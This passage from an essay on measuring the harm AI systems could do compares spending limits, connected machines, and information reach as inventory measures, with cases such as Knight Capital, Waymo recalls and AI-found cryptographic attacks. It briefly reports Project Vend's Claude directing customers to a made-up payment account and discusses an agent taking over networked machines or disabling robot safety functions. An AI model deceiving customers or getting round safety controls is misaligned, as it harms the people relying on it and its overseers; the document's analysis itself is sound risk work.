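Contracts are the hardest to measure because signing one may cost nothing. Suppose the warehouse system agrees to deliver 1,000 tonnes of fertiliser next spring at $400 a tonne, and the company's suppliers then raise their price to $700. The company loses $300,000, however little money the system held when it signed.

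| Sum | Does it cap the direct loss? |
|---|---|
| Prepaid balance | Yes, if nobody can top it up and it can't go below zero |
| Limit per payment | No, because the number of payments can grow |
| Limit on total payments | Yes, for payments in that period, if software blocks anything above it |
| Credit line | Yes, apart from interest and fees, if the system can't open another |
| Shares bought outright | Yes, at the price paid |
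| Borrowed shares sold | No |
| Contracts | Only if there is a limit on both the number of contracts and the cost of each |

### A limit per order

Suppose a fault makes each of the warehouse system's 50 instances place ten orders an hour at its limit of $20,000 per order, and nobody notices for eight hours:

50 instances × 10 orders per hour × 8 hours × $20,000 = $80 million

None of the 4,000 orders breaks the rule.

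The company has committed $80 million but hasn't necessarily lost it. If it can resell the goods for 80 per cent of what it paid, it loses $16 million. If the orders went to a fraudster who never delivers, it could lose everything it paid. The company's bank balance limits the commitment only if suppliers want payment in advance. Suppliers who invoice after delivery would let the system commit money the company doesn't have.

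A daily limit of $200,000 for the whole system would stop it after ten orders of the maximum size, or after twenty if the eight hours included midnight, when the limit resets. If each instance had its own $200,000 limit instead, together they could commit $10 million a day.

### Selling borrowed shares

To sell a share short, a trader borrows it, sells it, and later buys a replacement to return to the lender. The trader profits if the price falls in the meantime.

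Suppose a system sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $50 each, which brings in $500,000. If the price rises to $200, replacing the shares costs $2 million, so the system loses $1.5 million. Each further $1 rise adds $10,000 to the loss, which has no limit because a share price has no maximum. If the system had bought the same shares at $50, it could have lost at most $500,000.

Brokers usually require a deposit and close the position if losses approach it. That keeps most losses small, but a price can jump while the market is closed, and the trader then owes any loss the deposit doesn't cover.

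### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made millions of unintended trades. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong.

The program took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the customer's order. Knight ran it on eight servers. When the company installed a new version that July, a technician missed one server, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the function that made this code stop, and had never retested the code after the move. On 1 August, a setting in some new orders activated the old code, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders.

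In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It had not arranged to borrow the shares it sold short. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The positions totalled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, far too quickly for a person to step in. Knight's monitoring tool relied on staff to watch it, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

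Staff also made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight's limit deserved no more credit than an operator's rule to fill a tank only halfway. American rules already required brokers to have controls that block orders above a preset amount of capital. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under those rules (SEC, 2013).

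Knight lost $460 million, and its trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Even a strict limit on Knight's own loss would therefore not have limited the losses of other traders.

### Signed spending limits

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, a set of technical rules for proving that a person authorised an agent's purchase. The proof is a "mandate", a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay. Users approve the exact purchase if they are present. If they will be away, they sign an "open" mandate that lists conditions, and the agent later completes a "closed" one for a particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two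 concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000.

Two of the conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* match the two kinds of spending limit. An "amount range" limits the size of each payment. A "budget" limits the total. Software adds each new payment to all earlier ones under the same mandate and rejects it if the sum is too high. The warehouse company's rule sets an amount range but no budget. Adding a $200,000 budget would cap total spending at that amount if all fifty instances shared one mandate, but fifty mandates with separate $200,000 budgets would still allow $10 million.

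People can also set the limits incorrectly. The documentation defines the amount range in cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Someone who confused the two units could set a limit a hundred times too high.

Knight lacked an automatic check independent of the faulty program, and AP2 includes one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. The companies that issue the payment credentials must check the limits using conventional code, not a language model. The specification doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent. Mandates apply only to purchases made through the protocol, so they wouldn't limit what the warehouse company owes under a contract its system agrees to by email.

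### Cards and wallets

For now, the main products that let agents pay by card rely on a person's approval. OpenAI launched a wallet for agents in November 2026, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents never see the card details and every purchase requires a security check. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the payments company Stripe describes its own similar product. The agent gets a single-use card number that can be restricted to a set amount and merchant, only after the user approves the request.

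Both companies expect to relax the requirement that users approve each purchase. Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without approval. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time. Approving each purchase is practical for someone buying a television, but a manager at the warehouse who had to approve 500 orders an hour would have about seven seconds for each.

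Agents that buy services from other software often use prepaid wallets. The most common system is x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of requesting it. A developer loads the agent's wallet with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each, and the agent spends them without asking anyone for approval.

Developers keep refilling these wallets, so they aren't good examples of a fixed stock. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. Among the active wallets that met its criteria, about 90 per cent received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71 per cent a year earlier. If a person makes a deposit once a month, the stock is still fixed during an accident that lasts an hour, but an automatic top-up can refill the wallet while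 the accident is happening.

A large prepaid balance can also disappear in one payment. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent someone $250,000 when it meant to send a small tip. A limit per payment would have prevented that, so an owner needs both kinds of limit.

### How much agents spend

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the busiest of the blockchains that carry them, by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 per cent were for less than 10 cents.

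Many of those payments may have nothing to do with AI, because any program can use x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million across three blockchains since May 2025. He removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then used two tests to identify agents. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required months of activity and either a listing in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. With these tests, he classed between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining money (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) as agents' spending. Hodge notes that these figures may be too low, because an agent that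 always buys the same service looks like a simple script.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* estimates that the x402 payment protocol handled $15 million across 109.6 million payments, excluding test activity, based on data up to April 2026. The paper describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give about 14 cents. Visa funded the research and helped build a competing protocol.

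Consumers have been slow to let agents buy things for them. Visa's chief executive said in September 2026 that people were adopting AI for shopping but that agentic payments had not arrived (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). Consumers' caution seems reasonable. In a Visa test, 22 agents each made 15 attempts to shop for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57 per cent of the attempts produced a suitable purchase or suggestion (Wahba, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, 2026).

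These volumes are a poor guide to how much an accident could cost. The x402 payments Hodge found, spanning more than a year, total less than the warehouse system could commit in one night.

### A shop with a small stake

Anthropic's Project Vend, in 2025, is a small example of a case where the amount of money under the system's control limited the direct loss. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

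The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Its worst losses came from metal cubes, which Claude bought at customers' request and then sold for less than they cost. Even with much worse decisions, Claude couldn't have lost the shop more than its starting money, provided that it couldn't borrow or sign contracts. Claude also told some customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers would have lost any money they sent to the wrong account, and those losses weren't limited to $1,000.

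### A prepaid balance and the four tests

A prepaid balance that nobody can top up is the first candidate to pass all four tests, though only for direct financial loss. It limits the loss whatever the cause, because a programming error, a fraud or a bad decision can take only what is there. It can't grow by borrowing. The owner can count it to the cent and reduce it by moving money out.

The other sums are less reliable measures than an account balance. A market position can change in value between counts, and contracts may be scattered across thousands of emails. A spending limit is as reliable as a balance only if separate software enforces it and the system can't change the limit.

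A balance can also grow without a top-up if the system earns money. If a trading agent turns $10,000 into $50,000, the owner's deposit at risk is still $10,000, but the agent can now buy five times as much. Moving the gains to another account every day would keep the balance close to its original size.

The harm an agent can do with money depends on what it buys as well as how much it spends. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy extra computing and other online services within limits set by the user, but a dollar limit doesn't specify what an agent could do with those services.

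Suppose the warehouse company replaced its per-order limit with a prepaid balance of $320,000, and ammonium nitrate cost $400 a tonne. The system could then spend the whole balance on another 800 tonnes. If the store had room, this would double the stock and increase the blast radius of an explosion by about a quarter. The company might lose no money on the purchase, because the fertiliser would be worth what it had paid.

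## Connected machines

Of the five candidates, connected machines are the most like a tank of chlorine. A connected machine is any device that an AI system can command, from a forklift to the switch on a fan. If the machine moves, it has energy that can injure someone directly, and calculating that energy takes only two measurements:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Each of the warehouse system's forklifts weighs 4,000 kilograms and travels at up to 3 metres a second, about twice walking pace, so it carries up to 18,000 joules of kinetic energy. Halving its mass would halve that figure, and halving its speed would cut it to a quarter.

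### How hard a robot may hit someone

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but some share a workspace with people. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which limits the force, pressure and speed of robots that might touch someone. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated these limits. The limits cover 29 regions of the body and come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured how much force and pressure 100 healthy adults could take before feeling pain. Pain starts before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure people.

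To obey a force limit, a robot needs to know how fast it may move before a collision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through the conversion. They model the collision as a moving mass that hits a stationary one, with a spring between them to represent the flesh. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed, and at that moment it holds:

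energy absorbed = ½ × (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass) × speed²

The most energy the flesh can take without pain is:

energy limit = greatest painless force² ÷ (2 × stiffness of the flesh)

Both masses are "effective" masses, meaning the share of the robot and of the body that takes part in the impact.

An arm that can take 150 newtons and has a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre can absorb about 0.28 joules. If the arm's effective mass is 2 kilograms and the robot's is 6, the robot may move at up to 0.61 metres a second. If a table traps the arm so that it can't recoil, the flesh has to absorb all of the robot's energy, and the limit drops to 0.31 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't model trapping in this way, and that its limits may underestimate the danger to a trapped neck, hand or arm.

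Here an energy limit does limit severity. As long as the motors don't keep pushing, a collision can't deliver more energy than the robot had, whether the cause was a programming error, a broken sensor or a badly trained model. To limit the energy the motors add, some engineers use an "energy tank", a running total in the control software that the controller's movements draw down. Once the total reaches zero, the controller can't add more energy. The method works even for a controller that learned its movements by trial and error. However, some designs refill the tank during use, which weakens the limit.

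The limit makes robots slow. For one light robot arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated an average limit of 2.2 metres a second if it might hit a hand that is free to move, and 0.22 if it might hit a face. An arm that can't tell which part of the body it might hit, or whether the person could recoil, has to stay at about 0.10 metres a second.

ISO 10218 also classifies robots by mass, force and speed, much as chemical rules use tonnage. A robot belongs to Class I if its arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at most 250 millimetres a second. Its kinetic energy is at most about 0.3 joules, while one of the warehouse forklifts carries nearly 60,000 times as much. The standard allows Class I robots to have less reliable safety controls than larger robots.

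### Knives and rotor blades

The same energy can do very different amounts of harm. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle causes sharp pain at an energy that is harmless from a foam ball, because the needle concentrates the energy on a tiny area. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether it is acceptable to give a knife to a robot too weak to hurt anyone. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the tool and the task as well as the arm.

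American rules for flying small drones over people combine an energy limit with a rule about blades. eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations* requires that any injury a drone causes be less severe than the injury from a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) of energy. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, sets a stricter limit of 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) for Category 2. Both categories also prohibit exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. A drone could have such parts and still be well within its energy limit.

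### Forklifts and fertiliser

At full speed, the warehouse system's twelve forklifts have a combined kinetic energy of 216 kilojoules, as much as is stored in 46 grams of TNT or a laptop battery.

The warehouse company's 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate hold about as much energy as 240 tonnes of TNT. This is about 1,100 gigajoules, or five million times the energy of the moving forklifts. The estimate assumes that each tonne of ammonium nitrate is equivalent to 0.3 tonnes of TNT. Rigby and colleagues' yields for the Beirut explosion imply about 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes of TNT per recorded tonne. By the American formula, the blast would still raise air pressure by one pound per square inch at a distance of more than a kilometre.

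Kinetic energy understates the damage that even the forklifts can do. A one-tonne pallet raised five metres has 49 kilojoules of potential energy, nearly three times the forklift's kinetic energy at full speed. A forklift can also hit a shelf repeatedly, because its battery can bring it back up to speed after each impact. If the battery holds 25 kilowatt-hours, or 90 megajoules, it can bring the forklift up to full speed about 5,000 times, ignoring losses.

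The ventilation control matters most because it can trigger the release of the energy stored in the fertiliser. A ranking by kinetic energy would put it last, since it has almost no moving mass. The energy of the moving parts is therefore a poor measure wherever a machine controls a larger store of energy.

The robot standard mostly avoids this problem by excluding such cases. ISO 10218-2 doesn't cover forklift trucks (ISO, 2025). It also omits the hazards of explosive environments, robots riding on driverless trucks, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. Its energy limits work because they apply where the robot's own movement is the main danger.

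### Taking a census

A useful census has to list what each machine governs as well as how it moves. The warehouse company's might look like this, if the forklifts can each lift a tonne:

| Machines | Mass and top speed | Kinetic energy | Payload | What they govern | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 forklifts | 4,000 kg each, 3 m/s | 216 kJ in total | 1 tonne each | Their loads, and anything they can hit | One shared version |
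| 1 ventilation control | Fixed in place | Almost none | None | 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, about 1,100 GJ | Its own |
| 8 other building controls | Fixed in place | Almost none | None | Heating, lighting and doors | One shared version |

The software column helps decide which machines to add together. The nearest equivalent to the single vessel in EPA's worst case is a group of machines that run the same software, because one fault can affect the whole group. If six of the forklifts came from another manufacturer and ran different software, a fault in either version would involve only 108 kilojoules.

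That separation wouldn't help if the mistake were in the AI system's own commands, since it directs all twelve. The company would need one total for each software version and another for everything the AI system can command.

The fifth column takes the most work because someone has to trace each control to the equipment it operates, then work out what harm that equipment prevents. A fan switch looks the same on a list of devices whether the fan cools an office or a fertiliser store.

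### A robotaxi fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows that a large fleet can be counted precisely. It announced two software recalls in November 2026, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in the United States. An ordinary carmaker has to find its customers, some of whom never respond. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator about an earlier recall, notes that Waymo owns every affected vehicle and that all of them had received the new software. These filings also group vehicles as a census would. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists the whole "5th Generation" driving system as the faulty component.

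If each car weighs 2,500 kilograms and drives at 65 miles an hour (29 metres a second), it has about 1.05 megajoules of kinetic energy. The whole fleet of 4,488 cars then has 4.7 gigajoules, about the same as one tonne of TNT. The warehouse company's fertiliser holds 240 times as much, but an explosion there wouldn't necessarily do 240 times as much harm. If all the cars crashed at that speed, thousands of people could die, because each car carries its energy to its passengers and other road users. Totals in joules are comparable only between machines that are similarly close to people.

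A larger fleet can multiply the harm from a shared fault, but one of the November recalls shows why it doesn't always. The software sometimes let cars enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. Waymo recorded eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Every car may have had the fault, but it could appear only when a car came to a closed lane, so only a few cars failed at a time.

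A bad software update could affect many more cars at once, since Waymo can update its whole fleet within hours. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded road that it couldn't cross, and NHTSA (2026) records that every affected vehicle had an interim update by the end of that day.

After California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country while it worked on a remedy. If the fastest remaining roads had a 45 mph limit, this would roughly halve a car's maximum kinetic energy. A lower top speed makes every kind of crash less severe, including unforeseen ones, whereas a software correction addresses only a known fault and may not work. Waymo had already issued a recall in June for cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic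 Control* (2026) reports that the regulator is also investigating whether an update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

The cars can still physically reach 65 miles an hour. Keeping them off freeways is more like an operator's rule to fill a tank only halfway than like installing a smaller tank.

### Armed drones

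An armed drone carries a hazard inventory in the original sense. If 200 drones each carry 3 kilograms of an explosive as powerful as TNT, together they carry 600 kilograms, whether a person or an AI system chooses the targets. The amount of explosive limits the energy they can release, and it can't increase in flight. The people who load the drones can measure it beforehand, and a commander can reduce it by using fewer drones or smaller warheads.

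The formula used for propane gives a blast radius of about 25 metres for 3 kilograms. As with the divided propane tanks, separate explosions cover more ground than one large one, so the 200 drones could affect almost six times the area of a single 600-kilogram explosion. The formula leaves out casing fragments, which can injure people well beyond the blast.

The payload is a much poorer guide to how many people could die. An inspector can count the people who live around a tank because the tank stays where it is. A drone that can fly 20 kilometres could explode anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, so anyone setting an upper limit on deaths has to assume that it reaches the most crowded spot. It could also hit a fuel depot or an ammunition store, and then most of the energy would come from the target.

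Escalation is harder still to limit. If a drone kills soldiers from a country not involved in the fighting, that country might respond with a much larger attack. The number of deaths that followed would depend on political decisions and both sides' weapons, so it could not be estimated from the drone's 3 kilograms of explosive.

### Machines that join later

An AI system can gain control of an existing forklift in seconds, but nobody could build a new one during an hour-long accident. Over longer periods, new machines also become connected. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025) and 3,871 in June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The recalls covered different software, so they only roughly indicate the fleet's growth, but a census of robotaxis clearly goes out of date within months.

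Sudden connections are the larger problem for a hazard inventory. If the company next door has thirty forklifts and a refrigeration plant on a network that the warehouse system can reach, a password or a programming error could give the system control of them all. As with access privileges, the count has to include every machine that isn't physically separated from the system. The system could also move an unconnected machine by persuading a driver to move it.

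Hartmann and colleagues found nothing on cybersecurity in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the robot standard, but the 2025 edition requires an assessment of cyber threats, protection against unauthorised access and rules for when local controls override remote ones. Hartmann and colleagues warn that an intruder could reprogram a robot or switch off its safety functions, and an AI agent with the same access could do so too.

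A census should record the speed and force that each machine's hardware allows, ignoring any limit set in software that the system might be able to change. If software holds a robot arm to 250 millimetres a second but its motors can reach 2 metres a second, the arm could have 64 times the kinetic energy it has at the software limit. Fitting weaker motors would prevent the arm from exceeding that limit.

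Machines that control large stores are the hardest to count. The computers that run pumps, furnaces and power stations have few moving parts of their own, and the stores they control may belong to other companies. The warehouse company can inspect its own building, but it can't find out what is behind every valve its system might reach over the internet. It can rule out most of those valves only by making sure the system can't reach them.

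The company has good ways to reduce the inventory within its own building. It could fit slower motors to the forklifts, put the ventilation on a separate timer or store less fertiliser. Selling one tonne of ammonium nitrate would remove about 6,500 times the combined kinetic energy of the twelve forklifts at full speed.

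## Harm through information and people

An AI system can do harm without controlling any machine, because people act on what it tells them. The hardest case for the five candidate measures is therefore a system that only produces text and has no money, machines or special access.

Suppose the warehouse company gives its customers a chat assistant that answers questions about fertiliser. The assistant uses the same model as the warehouse system, so its training compute is also 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest of its inventory is one instance, with no access, money or machines.

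Suppose the assistant wrongly tells farmers that ammonium nitrate is safe to store next to hay. If 3,000 farmers follow the advice and each has 20 tonnes, the error affects 60,000 tonnes, or 75 times the stock in the warehouse. The assistant is purely a trigger, and the stores are in barns that wouldn't appear on any list of what it controls.

Text can also multiply as it spreads, which chemicals can't do. A tonne of chlorine is still one tonne after it moves to another site, but someone who forwards a message keeps the original. If everyone who receives a message sends it to two new people, the thirtieth round alone reaches about a billion people. Few messages spread nearly that far, but nobody can count the copies in advance. Text therefore fails the fixed-stock test for the same reason an infection does.

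### Two attacks at the same price

Recent work on cryptography shows that the cost of producing information is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found at a cost of about $100,000 each.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message or published a program). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert in this type of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical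 to attack.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version the model studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only on seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attacks on seven rounds, but it assumes that the attacker can get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which makes it completely impractical. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality, although they cost the same.

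Neither attack put anyone's data at risk, because no product used HAWK and full AES has ten rounds. If banks had adopted the smallest version of HAWK, the same $100,000 could have let criminals forge the banks' signatures. The harm such a result could do depends on how much relies on the broken component, not the resources spent breaking it. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that, in a test, an AI model that anyone can download broke into six versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, for about $1,000 each.

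By December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure, according to a joint statement by the companies (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are mathematical, so they were there from the start. Finding them did not increase the harm they could allow, but someone now knows how to exploit them.

The companies told the American government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and didn't name the affected algorithms.

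Restricting access is sensible, but it can't stop someone else from making the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they say in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A later discovery would probably also cost less, since the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling.

### Counting what depends on a component

If the harm depends on how many systems rely on a component, an inventory could count those systems. For web encryption, Cloudflare Radar's public website *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* already tracks the share of web traffic that uses encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Cloudflare, which owns the site, carries traffic for many other companies' websites.

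The count depends heavily on which component is broken. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on a secret key, and the browser checks a certificate that proves the site's identity. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare use the newer, quantum-resistant method to agree on a key, but still rely on older certificates. A flaw in the older key agreement would affect at most 27 per cent of the connections, while a flaw in the certificates could affect all of them. These figures only illustrate the method, because nobody outside the companies and the government knows which algorithms are weak.

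Counting connections is also a crude measure because it gives a connection to a power grid's control room the same weight as one used to read a recipe. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that cryptography protects bank logins, private calls, cars and city power grids.

Owners can reduce their dependence, but only slowly. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that post-quantum encryption had just begun to protect most human-initiated internet traffic in late October 2025. The unprotected share fell from nearly half then to 27 per cent a little over a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027. American government agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

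Upgrading encryption can't protect data that someone has already copied, because the copy keeps its old encryption. Matishak and Martin report a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. This part of the stock can therefore grow, but the data's owners can't reduce it.

The number of systems that depend on a component does well on the fixed-stock test over short periods, because millions of devices won't adopt a new cipher during an accident that lasts a few hours. It also roughly limits how many systems a flaw in the component can directly expose.

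It is hard to set an upper limit on the harm an AI system could do by finding flaws, because nobody knows which component it will break next. The same model found attacks on both HAWK and AES, which are unrelated designs. A limit that covered any possible discovery would have to include everything that depends on a cipher or program, which is most of the economy.

One possible measure is how quickly an organisation can replace a broken component, whichever one it is. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this "agility", rather than faith in any single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. But agility only limits how long an organisation is exposed, so one that can replace a component in a day could still be harmed by an attacker who needs an hour.

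### Counting users

The obvious measure for bad advice is the number of people who receive it, and that number is now very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year. Adding the two figures would be misleading because they cover different periods and many people use both companies' products.

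The expected number of people harmed by a piece of advice grows in proportion to the number who receive it. If the advice harms one in every million recipients, a service that gives it to 10,000 people will probably harm nobody, while one that gives it to 1.2 billion will harm about 1,200.

Human advisers make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one at once. Suppose 1,000 advisers have 1,000 clients each, and every adviser independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving a particular piece of bad advice. About ten of them will give it, to a total of 10,000 clients. If a single AI system with the same 1 per cent chance advises all million clients instead, the average number misadvised is still 10,000. But the system has a 99 per cent chance of misadvising nobody and a 1 per cent chance of misadvising everyone, which is about 100 times as many people as the human advisers would typically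 misadvise.

The best-known estimate of errors at this scale concerns the AI answers that Google shows above its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to check the answers to 4,326 searches. About one in ten answers contained false information. Google handles roughly 5 trillion searches a year, from which TechSpot calculates more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. This figure assumes that every search produces an AI answer and that the test questions are as hard as ordinary ones. Oumi also checked the answers with AI tools, which may have made mistakes.

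Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure harm, because most of the errors would differ from one another and many would be trivial. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers without the AI.

The same study found that accuracy had risen from 85 to 91 per cent in a few months, which cut the error rate by 40 per cent. Growth in use can offset much of such a gain. If the Gemini app had improved by the same proportion while its users increased from 650 million to 1 billion, and each user asked as many questions as before, total errors would have fallen by only 8 per cent.

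Persuasion is harder to measure, because its effects don't always grow in proportion to the number of people reached. In the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed political issues with AI models given randomly assigned instructions. Instructions that led a model to make more factual claims also tended to make it more persuasive, and a model can produce extra claims with almost no additional computation.

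People may not vote according to the attitudes they express after a conversation, but suppose a system talks to 2 million voters and 1 in 200 switches from the leading candidate to the runner-up. Those 10,000 switches shift the margin by 20,000 votes, enough to overturn a majority of 15,000. With half as many conversations, the margin would shift by 10,000 and the leading candidate would still win. A count of users is not enough to predict which outcome will occur or to measure the harm of electing the wrong government.

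A company can count its users in advance, and the EU's AI Act includes user numbers among its criteria for systemic risk. The company can also reduce its reach, for example by releasing each update to 1 per cent of users first, although for OpenAI that would still be 12 million people.

The number of users is not an upper limit on the number of people harmed, because the harm can also reach people who don't use the system. One user might be a hospital pharmacist who dispenses the wrong dose to every patient, or a farmer whose barn is next to a school. The number of users also fails the fixed-stock test, even if the company stops accepting new users, because existing users can forward what they have read.

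### What capability tests measure

A third option is to measure what a model could help someone do. AI companies already test for dangerous abilities and base some of their precautions on the results. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore planned to release the model widely but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic has worked with academics at three universities on CryptanalysisBench, which tests how well AI models can break a collection of ciphers.

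Companies also test models for dangerous biological knowledge. In some tests, a model answers expert questions about laboratory work. Others compare beginners who have the model's help with beginners who have only a search engine. Both kinds measure how far a model could fill gaps in someone's knowledge. They don't measure whether that person could get the materials, and no formula converts a score into a number of casualties.

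A test result shows only the least that a model can do, so it can't establish a ceiling on the model's abilities. For example, Mythos Preview at first wouldn't seriously attempt the AES problem because it considered an improvement impossible. An Anthropic researcher then sent a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas, and it found the attack within days. A tester who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure.

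Results also go out of date. According to Anthropic, language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years, all within one year. Even the same model can score higher if someone gives it better tools or instructions.

Capability tests do better on the other two properties. A developer can run them before release, when there are no users to count, and then withhold the model or restrict who may use its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. Test results are a proxy, though probably a better one than training compute because they measure the dangerous ability directly.

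### What the recipients have

Information harms people only when someone acts on it, and that person usually needs materials, equipment or access. What the recipients can do might therefore limit the harm. If so, the AI system's inventory could be unlimited in principle without increasing the harm, and regulators could go back to counting physical things.

Some evidence strongly supports the view that dangerous information is harmless without the means to use it. A perfect bomb design is useless to someone without plutonium. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published papers describing new attacks on the mathematical problems behind quantum-resistant encryption. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) points out that the attacks need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer to run than the life of the galaxy. The papers are therefore harmless for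 now, however many copies exist.

The limit applies even to the fertiliser assistant. If the company's sales records show that its customers hold 60,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, and only those customers read the assistant's storage advice, bad advice can't cause more than 60,000 tonnes to explode.

The argument is much weaker when the necessary equipment is common. Mythos Preview also found an attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. If an attack like that worked on a widely used cipher, almost anyone with a computer and a way to collect the encrypted data could carry it out.

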